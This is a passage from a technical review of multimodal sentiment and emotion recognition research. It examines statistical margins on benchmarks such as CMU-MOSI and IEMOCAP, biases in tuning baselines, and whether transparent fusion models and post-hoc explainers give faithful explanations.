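An accuracy of 83% on the 686 test clips of CMU-MOSI has a standard error of 1.4 points, so the 95% margin is about ±2.8 points. On the 4,659 test clips of CMU-MOSEI, the margin is about ±1.1 points.

The size of the IEMOCAP test set varies between papers. *Multimodal End-to-End Sparse Model for Emotion Recognition* (2021) had to create a new split because, it reports, the preprocessed data that researchers share has no identifiers linking it to the original recordings. *GatedxLSTM* keeps 4,490 utterances with the four usual emotions and tests on a tenth of them, about 450. Testing on a fifth would use about 900. At 87% accuracy, the margin of error is ±3.1 points with 450 utterances and ±2.2 with 900.

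The gap between two models on the same test set has a smaller margin of error than these figures imply, because many clips are easy or hard for both. Only clips that one model gets right and the other gets wrong affect the gap. If these clips are a fraction d of the test set, the standard error of the gap is approximately √(d / n). Papers rarely report d, so the table gives the 95% margin for two plausible values of d.

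| Comparison | G | Test clips | Margin, d = 10% | Margin, d = 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routing and MulT, CMU-MOSEI, two classes | 0.8 | 4,659 | ±0.9 | ±1.3 |
| InTense and MulT, CMU-MOSEI | 0.6 | 4,659 | ±0.9 | ±1.3 |
| Routing and MulT, IEMOCAP sad | 1.0 | 900 (assumed) | ±2.1 | ±2.9 |
| Routing and MulT, IEMOCAP neutral | 2.0 | 900 (assumed) | ±2.1 | ±2.9 |
| Routing and MulT, IEMOCAP happy | 3.4 | 900 (assumed) | ±2.1 | ±2.9 |
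| InTense and MulT, CMU-MOSI | 3.0 | 686 | ±2.4 | ±3.3 |
| I2MoE and MulT, CMU-MOSI | −3.1 | 686 | ±2.4 | ±3.3 |

The first four gaps are within the margin for either value of d. The two CMU-MOSI gaps are outside it only if the models differ on few clips. Only the 3.4-point gap for "happy" is outside it for both values, and with 450 test utterances, that gap would also be within the margin if d were 20%. The 7.8-point gap between low-rank fusion and MulT in the I2MoE study is far too large to be sampling error.

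These margins assume that the clips are independent and that each score comes from one run. Averaging over several runs narrows the margins somewhat for InTense and I2MoE. Clips from the same speaker tend to be similar, which widens the margins. IEMOCAP has only ten speakers, so its true margins may be much wider than those in the table.

Many of the gains reported in the sentiment literature are smaller than this. *Robust Multimodal Sentiment Analysis via Double Information Bottleneck* (2025) presents a 0.5-point gain over a close rival on CMU-MOSI as an improvement, but that amounts to three or four more correct answers on 686 clips.

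### Paired tests and repeated seeds

A paired test compares two models clip by clip. Suppose that on the CMU-MOSI test set, model A alone is right on 45 clips and model B alone is right on 25. The gap is 20 clips, or 2.9 points. If the models were equally good, the gap across the 70 clips on which they differ would average zero, with a standard deviation of √70, or 8.4 clips. A gap of 20 is 2.4 standard deviations, and one at least that large would happen by chance less than 2% of the time. A reader with only the two accuracies would have to treat them as independent, and the same gap would then be just 1.4 standard errors, well within chance. Researchers could make the paired test possible by publishing each model's prediction for every clip.

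Accuracy also varies by chance between training runs of the same design, because the seed determines the network's initial weights and the order of its training examples. *Reliability-aware Cross-sample Enhancement for Robust Multimodal Sentiment Analysis* (2026) reports a two-class accuracy of 88.98 ± 0.97 on CMU-MOSI (95% interval, five seeds). That implies a standard deviation of about 0.8 points between runs, so two single runs of this model would often differ by a point, and occasionally by more than two.

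The paper presents its narrow intervals as a sign of stable and reproducible results, but they show this only for its test set. All five runs used the same 686 clips. At 89% accuracy, the sampling margin for that many clips is ±2.3 points, which is more than twice the seed interval and can't be reduced by running more seeds.

*Tri-Subspaces Disentanglement for Multimodal Sentiment Analysis* (2026) tests for chance more thoroughly than most papers. It runs every method with the same five seeds, applies a paired t-test to the five differences in score, and uses a stricter threshold for significance to account for the number of tests (Holm correction). Without this correction, a table with 20 comparisons would contain one "significant" result on average at the 5% threshold, even if all the models were equally good. The test still doesn't measure whether the differences would hold on new clips.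 Sharing seeds may also help less than it seems to, because the same seed gives different architectures unrelated initial weights.

Cross-validation partly captures both kinds of chance, since every fold has new test clips and a newly trained model. On CMU-MOSI, SimBaMM-CLS's results had a standard deviation of 5.4 points across folds. With that much variation, a 2-point gap in a single test is weak evidence of a real difference.

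### Who tunes the baseline?

Researchers tend to tune their new model more than the baselines because they know it better and want it to win. This distorts the results even when no one is being dishonest.

The reported gap is most distorted when researchers choose the best version of a model by its test score. If 20 versions are equally good and their test scores vary with a standard deviation of 1 point, the best will score about 1.9 points above the average by luck alone. Choosing by validation score avoids this inflation, but CMU-MOSI has only 229 validation clips, so the choice is partly random.

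In its original paper, AUG, a method that strengthens weak modalities through boosting, beat a wide range of rivals on CREMA-D, a dataset of actors expressing emotions. But Rheude and colleagues found that the experiment had no validation set, so AUG's developers had selected their model on the test data, and that some actors appeared in both the training and the test data. When Rheude and colleagues separated the actors and tuned the methods equally, AUG scored 61.1%, barely above the 60.8% for sound alone and 6 points below SimBaMM-CLS.

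In research on transparent fusion, the new model is usually the transparent one, so this bias makes the accuracy gap look smaller than it is. Routing's results fit that pattern. Its designers reported a gap of 0.8 points to MulT for two-class sentiment on CMU-MOSEI. When Varshneya and colleagues ran routing as a baseline for InTense, the gap was 1.9 points on the same task and 5.9 on CMU-MOSI. In Moattari's study, which tuned only the tree models, routing apparently failed completely. The original study may overstate what routing can do and the reruns may understate it, so the true gap probably lies between their results.

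I2MoE had a similar advantage over its baselines, because Xin and colleagues apparently tuned the weight of its interaction loss for each dataset, while MulT probably ran with settings from 2019.

### Better encoders can matter more than fusion

In the MulT paper, a text-only transformer was 46.5% accurate on seven-class CMU-MOSEI sentiment without word alignment. Joining the outputs of three single-modality transformers raised this to 47.9%, and MulT reached 50.7%. MulT's cross-attention therefore added 2.8 points over simple late fusion, and sound and face together added 4.2 points over text alone.

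Those models represented words with GloVe, which gives a word the same vector in every sentence. Rheude and colleagues used BERT, which adjusts each word's vector to its context. Their text-only model scored 51.4% and their MulT scored 51.5%, so fusion added almost nothing when the text encoder was BERT. The test clips differ, so the comparison with the earlier models is rough, but replacing the text encoder seems to have gained about as much as adding two modalities and cross-attention did in 2019.

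Rheude and colleagues conclude that strong single-modality encoders and careful tuning matter more than elaborate fusion. Transparent fusion models can benefit from better encoders, because a design that restricts only the fusion step can use any new encoder. Concept bottlenecks benefit too. On ImageNet100, Tapli and colleagues' best bottleneck scored 96.1% with the strongest encoder, while an unrestricted classifier scored 91.3% with the weakest. Comparing only these two models would make the bottleneck appear 4.8 points more accurate, even though it was less accurate than the unrestricted classifier whenever both used the same encoder.

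## Are the models that match transformers really transparent?

The terms of a transparent model can add up exactly to its prediction and still mislead people. For example, a term labeled "text and voice together" could mostly reflect the words alone. An explanation is faithful if it describes what the model computed, and plausible if people find it reasonable. It can easily be one without the other, and most human studies of these models test only plausibility.

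### Three explanations of one prediction

The earlier example of residual training had four equally common kinds of clip, with correct ratings of +3 (praise, warm voice), −2 (praise, flat voice), +1 (plain statement, warm voice) and −1 (plain statement, flat voice). Suppose a model gets all four right. Its score for the sarcastic review, the second kind, could split up in at least three ways:

| Split | Text and voice separately | Combination | Total |
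|---|---|---|---|
| Everything in the combination | 0 | −2 | −2 |
| Residual, as in the earlier example | +1 | −3 | −2 |
| Averaged | −1.25 | −0.75 | −2 |

The averaged split uses the EMAP formula, which adds the mean rating for praise (0.5) to the mean for a flat voice (−1.5) and subtracts the overall mean (0.25). All three splits also give the right ratings for the other kinds of clip, so they all get the same score on any accuracy measure. But people would draw different conclusions from them. In the residual split, the combination turns mild praise into a negative review, whereas in the averaged split the flat voice already makes the review negative and the combination makes it slightly more negative.

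Training doesn't necessarily decide between the residual and averaged splits. MRO minimises absolute error on ratings, and in each split the single-modality terms miss the four correct ratings by a total of 3. The size of an interaction must therefore be defined before anyone can check whether a model's figure for it is correct.

### The separation test

Wörtwein and colleagues extend EMAP to three modalities. They define the single-modality part of a model f as

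UC(t, v, a) = f̄(t, ·, ·) + f̄(·, v, ·) + f̄(·, ·, a) − 2f̄(·, ·, ·)

where t, v and a are the text, video and sound of a clip, and each dot means averaging over that input. A similar formula gives the two-modality part, BI, by averaging over one input at a time and subtracting the single-modality part. Whatever remains needs all three modalities.

The test applies these formulas to the terms that are supposed to contain only interactions. If ŷ₂ is the sum of the pair terms and ŷ₃ the three-way term, the score is

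|UC(ŷ₂ + ŷ₃)| + |BI(ŷ₃)|

averaged over the test clips and divided by the standard deviation of the correct ratings. Zero means perfect separation. The test needs to look for errors in only one direction, because a function that receives only text can't contain an interaction.

The three splits above score 0.91, 0.59 and 0. The residual split fails even though its numbers explain sarcasm reasonably well, so a high score means that a split does not match one particular definition, but its explanation may still make sense. Like EMAP, the test also averages over mismatched inputs.

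Wörtwein and colleagues first used two artificial datasets with known answers. In one, the label was the sum of three inputs, so every interaction term should have been zero. In the other, it was the sum of the inputs' three pairwise products. On both datasets, Multimodal Routing and the jointly trained seven-function model separated the effects poorly, while MRO and its sequential variant separated them with almost no error.

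The results on real data were similar. The table gives bootstrap intervals for models trained without the usual early stopping, which ends training when validation performance stops improving.

| Task | Joint training | Sequential | MRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| CMU-MOSI, sentiment | 0.14–0.15 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| CMU-MOSEI, sentiment | 0.41–0.42 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| CMU-MOSEI, polarity | 0.44–0.45 | 0.04 | 0.00 |
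| CMU-MOSEI, happiness | 0.44–0.45 | 0.15 | 0.01 |
| IEMOCAP, arousal | 0.41–0.42 | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| IEMOCAP, valence | 0.20–0.21 | 0.00 | 0.05–0.06 |
| SEWA, arousal | 0.81–0.87 | 0.00 | 0.00–0.01 |
| SEWA, valence | 0.29–0.31 | 0.00 | 0.02–0.03 |
| TPOT, emotional state | 0.29 | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| Instagram, intent | 0.12–0.13 | 0.00–0.01 | 0.02 |

With joint training on SEWA arousal, the misplaced effects were nearly as large as the spread of the ratings. Transformers did no better than the small perceptron networks in the table. On CMU-MOSEI sentiment, a jointly trained transformer version scored 0.64 to 0.67, and MRO training reduced the score to 0.01.

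The near-zero scores come from training runs without early stopping and the published accuracies from runs with it, because Wörtwein and colleagues expect models trained without it to generalise less well. Stopping early can hurt separation because the single-modality functions have learned little in the first epochs, so the interaction functions start predicting what the words or the voice alone could predict. Even with early stopping, though, MRO and the sequential variant separated the effects significantly better than joint training or routing.

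Accuracy does not indicate whether separation is poor. When Wörtwein and colleagues removed the stop-gradient from MRO, the separation score, where higher is worse, rose from 0.01 to 0.16 for happiness on CMU-MOSEI and from 0.00 to between 0.17 and 0.19 for polarity. Predictive performance stayed within half a point of MRO's published results on both tasks.

These findings change how routing weights should be interpreted. In the 2020 study of Multimodal Routing, the combined text and sound feature had a very high average weight for the most positive label. That could mean that positive opinions depend on how words and tone interact, or the weight might mostly reflect words such as "wonderful", since the combined feature also has access to everything in the text.

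### Concept leakage

Leakage, where concept scores carry information about the label that the concepts' names don't express, is a similar problem for concept bottlenecks.

In the earlier example of 200 reviews (70 with sincere praise, 30 with sarcastic praise and 100 plainly negative), a yes-or-no concept for "word of praise" allowed at most 85% accuracy. Suppose a jointly trained detector returns 0.9 for sincere praise, 0.7 for sarcastic praise and 0.1 for the rest. A classifier with a cut-off at 0.8 then gets every review right. Someone reading the scores would think the sarcastic reviews contained slightly less praise, when the gap between 0.7 and 0.9 actually reflects the speaker's voice. Rounding the scores to 0 or 1 would remove that information and return accuracy to 85%.

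Leakage may partly explain why published bottlenecks identify far more of the birds in CUB than Saralajew and colleagues could from the annotated concepts alone.

Reducing leakage can lower accuracy, though perhaps by only a few points. Independent training keeps the classifier from exploiting hidden information, and models trained this way had the largest accuracy gap on every dataset Moreau and colleagues tested. But leakage may not explain the whole gap, because the models also differed in their classifiers. On CUB, their gap was at most 4 points larger than that of the other bottlenecks with linear classifiers.

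Tapli and colleagues' non-linear concept detector is more encouraging. It stops a bottleneck from scoring well with meaningless concepts, yet its best versions were nearly as accurate as a linear probe. Preventing this kind of leakage reduces accuracy only slightly if the concept vocabulary fits the task.

### What people were asked

Xin and colleagues asked 15 people to each rate how much sense I2MoE's expert weights made for 20 films. Of the 300 ratings, 19.4% were "completely makes sense", 51.0% "mostly makes sense", 19.7% neutral and 9.7% negative. The 70.4% positive share would have a margin of error of about ±5 points if the ratings were independent, but ratings from the same person tend to be similar, so the true margin is probably wider.

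This measures plausibility. Raters could judge whether a cartoon poster ought to matter for the label "animation", but they could not tell whether the expert for unique image information was unaffected by the plot description. The study also lacked a control group with shuffled weights, which people might have found reasonable too. A direct test of faithfulness would replace the plot with noise in the trained model and check whether the image expert's output stayed the same.

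Xin and colleagues instead measured how often the experts disagreed. On CMU-MOSI, all of them predicted the same label for 40% of the test clips. Any set of weights would have produced the same label for those clips, so the weights can't explain why the model chose it. The training loss that makes the experts specialise also had a very small weight on this dataset.

Moattari compared two ways of measuring which features matter in a tree ensemble. In the default measure, a feature's score counts every split that separates the classes well. The modified measure gives more weight to splits that gather positive cases, such as happy clips, in one branch. According to the paper's abstract, the modified measure had higher agreement with human annotators than the default, at 62.2% against 43.2% on IEMOCAP and 46.7% against 32.1% on CMU-MOSI.

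The evidence behind these percentages is weak. For IEMOCAP, Moattari scored 12 highlighted features per method, giving each feature up to one point each for the word, the facial expression and the sound. The modified version got 24.87 of 36 points, which is 69.1% rather than the reported 62.2%. The default version got 15.55, which is 43.2%, as reported. For CMU-MOSI, there were eight features, and the modified version got 16.82 of 24 points, or 70.1%. Dividing 16.82 by 36 instead gives the abstract's 46.7%. Moattari doesn't say how many annotators took part.

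A larger test used a dictionary of words that annotators had labelled "happy" or "sad". Moattari grouped the words into 100 clusters and checked whether the importance scores assigned each cluster to the right emotion. The best of 13 formulas averaged 45% agreement, and the default averaged 25%. That gap exaggerates the advantage, because the best formula was chosen using the same labels it was scored on. The formula that Moattari defines as the modified importance is closest to one that averaged 26%.

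Even a large and careful version of this study would not show that the modified importance is more faithful. Seven of the default method's 12 words for IEMOCAP were stop-words (words like "the" or "of"), which earned no points, but if the forest relies on stop-words, a faithful explanation should list them. A method that favours emotional words will score well with annotators whether or not the forest uses those words. Moattari also calculated both kinds of importance as summaries after training, so they are closer to post-hoc explanations than the phrase "interpretable by design" suggests.

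Wörtwein and colleagues asked the better question of whether a model uses interactions more on the clips where people need them. In their rating study (40 crowd workers, 100 IEMOCAP clips), they measured how much people relied on an interaction for each clip by the error of the linear combination of single-modality ratings. For valence, this error had a correlation of 0.20 with the size of MRO's interaction terms (p = 0.043), so it accounts for about 4% of their variation. The correlation for arousal was not significant.

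They found similarly small effects on two other datasets. On TPOT, removing the interaction terms changed the predicted probabilities by a total of 0.299 for clips in which annotators found at least two modalities informative, and by 0.264 for clips with only one. The largest possible change is 2. On Instagram, the change was 0.317 for posts whose image and caption amplify each other, 0.272 where they have the same meaning, and 0.256 where their meanings conflict. Conflicting posts may have needed interactions least because a conflict between image and caption can average out, as when a positive caption and a negative image make a neutral post.

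### Explaining the opaque model instead

If built-in explanations need this much checking, it may be better to keep the most accurate model and explain it afterwards. *Layer-Wise Modality Decomposition for Interpretable Multimodal Sensor Fusion* (Park, Park et al., 2025) argues that additive models struggle to capture interactions because of their constraints. A post-hoc method avoids those constraints, but its explanation may not match what the network computes.

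*LEMON* (Qin, Sloan and colleagues, 2026) presents a multimodal version of LIME that needs no access to the network's internals.

1. Divide the input into units such as words, image regions and laboratory values.
2. Switch off random sets of units and record the network's score each time. The experiments on visual question answering use 800 such variations.
3. Fit a linear formula, score ≈ β₀ + Σⱼ βⱼzⱼ, where zⱼ is 1 if unit j is on and 0 if it is off. Variations closer to the original input count more.
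4. Rank the units by the size of their coefficients, and the modalities by the combined size of theirs.

The fit penalises large coefficients both individually and by modality, so it can keep the explanation short by dropping single units or a whole modality.

The formula is additive, so it can't represent interactions. Suppose a network gives the sarcastic review −2, its words alone +2, its voice alone −1 and an empty input 0. Without weights or penalties, the best linear fit is 0.75 + 0.5 × text − 2.5 × voice, which predicts −1.25 for the full review instead of −2. A reader would see a negative voice outweighing mildly positive words, but not that the combination mattered. Giving more weight to the full review would improve that prediction but still wouldn't show the interaction.

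Qin and colleagues tested faithfulness by removing units in order of importance and measuring how far the network's score fell. A higher deletion score means the explanation identified units that the network relied on. The rival methods are DIME, which separates single-modality effects from interactions, and MM-SHAP, a version of SHAP for images and text. Stability is the rank correlation between importance scores from repeated runs.

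| Network and method | Deletion score | Stability | Network runs per explanation | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, DIME | 1.28 ± 2.86 | 0.92 | 180,857 | 61.3 |
| CLIP, MM-SHAP | 0.76 ± 2.53 | 0.72 | 96,030 | 9.8 |
| CLIP, LEMON | 1.10 ± 2.84 | 0.68 | 2,714 | 7.5 |
| LXMERT, DIME | 1.41 ± 0.65 | 0.55 | 263,610 | 42.6 |
| LXMERT, MM-SHAP | 0.99 ± 0.48 | 0.69 | 103,622 | 30.7 |
| LXMERT, LEMON | 1.37 ± 0.39 | 0.60 | 5,126 | 20.6 |

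LEMON came close to DIME's deletion scores with a small fraction of the computation. But a stability of 0.6 to 0.7 means that explaining the same prediction twice can give noticeably different rankings. A trained model that computes its prediction as a sum of contributions gives the same ranking each time. Deletion also creates inputs unlike anything in the training data, which may account for part of the fall in score. A comparison with deleting units in random order would help, but the results table doesn't include one.

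Qin and colleagues also compared LEMON's explanations of a chest X-ray model with areas that radiologists had marked. They used 24 pairs of a patient study and a finding, 11 of which concerned an enlarged heart. The eight most important image regions covered a median of 97.2% of the marked area, but only 41.2% of their weight fell inside it. These figures again measure plausibility, in this case agreement with radiologists.

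In one case, the model predicted edema with a probability of 97.7%. LEMON gave nearly all the weight in the text to the word "edema" in the clinical notes, while the evidence from the image was diffuse. If the model did rely on that word, the explanation is faithful and a hospital would want to know, even though the explanation would score poorly on overlap with the radiologists' marks.

### Splitting a network layer by layer

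Park and colleagues' method uses the network's internals. They tested it on networks that detect vehicles from cameras, radar and LiDAR (a laser scanner). The method first runs the network normally and records the ratio of output to input at every activation function, the non-linear step after a layer. It then runs the network again with those ratios fixed, which makes the network linear for that input. The prediction then splits exactly into a camera part, a radar part and a bias part that belongs to neither sensor.

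A common activation function, ReLU, returns its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. The table shows one neuron in two situations:

| Camera signal | Radar signal | Output | Recorded ratio | Camera part | Radar part |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +3 | −1 | 2 | 1 | +3 | −1 |
| +1 | −3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the second row, the radar cancelled a detection that the camera alone would have made, but both parts of the split are zero. Although the parts add up correctly in both rows, they don't show the interaction that determined the ratio.

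Park and colleagues checked the method by replacing one sensor's data with an unrelated sample. When they replaced the radar data, the radar part's correlation with its original output was only 0.05, while the camera part's was 1.00. The radar figure is informative, but the camera figure largely follows from the design, because the camera part uses only camera data and ratios recorded before the replacement. In the network with LiDAR and a camera, the camera part still had a correlation of 0.44 with its original output after they replaced the camera data, so much of that part didn't depend on the camera data.

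The bias part is a larger problem. It contains constants and higher-order interactions, and Park and colleagues observe that it can detect some vehicles by itself. They tried using SHAP to divide it between the camera and the radar. When they then replaced the radar data, the camera part had a correlation of 0.94 with its original output, compared with 0.69 for SHAP alone. When they replaced the camera data, the radar part had a correlation of 0.89, compared with 0.67 for SHAP alone.

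They also acknowledge that attention multiplies signals from different modalities, and that their method can't fully assign those products to one modality. This limitation would matter a great deal for MulT, because its core operation is cross-attention.

So neither side of the debate can assume its explanations are faithful. A jointly trained model's output is exactly the sum of its terms, but its interaction terms can contain large single-modality effects. A predictor built from post-hoc explanations can keep much of the original network's accuracy, as the predictor built from SHAP explanations of tabular data did, but it can make the same predictions as the network for different reasons.

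The formulas behind the separation test apply to any trained model with three inputs, so one could use them to split MulT's predictions into single-modality, pair and three-way parts and compare these with MRO's terms for the same clips. But computing the exact averages for N clips requires N³ runs of the network, or about 323 million for the 686 test clips of CMU-MOSI, while MRO provides its terms in a single run.
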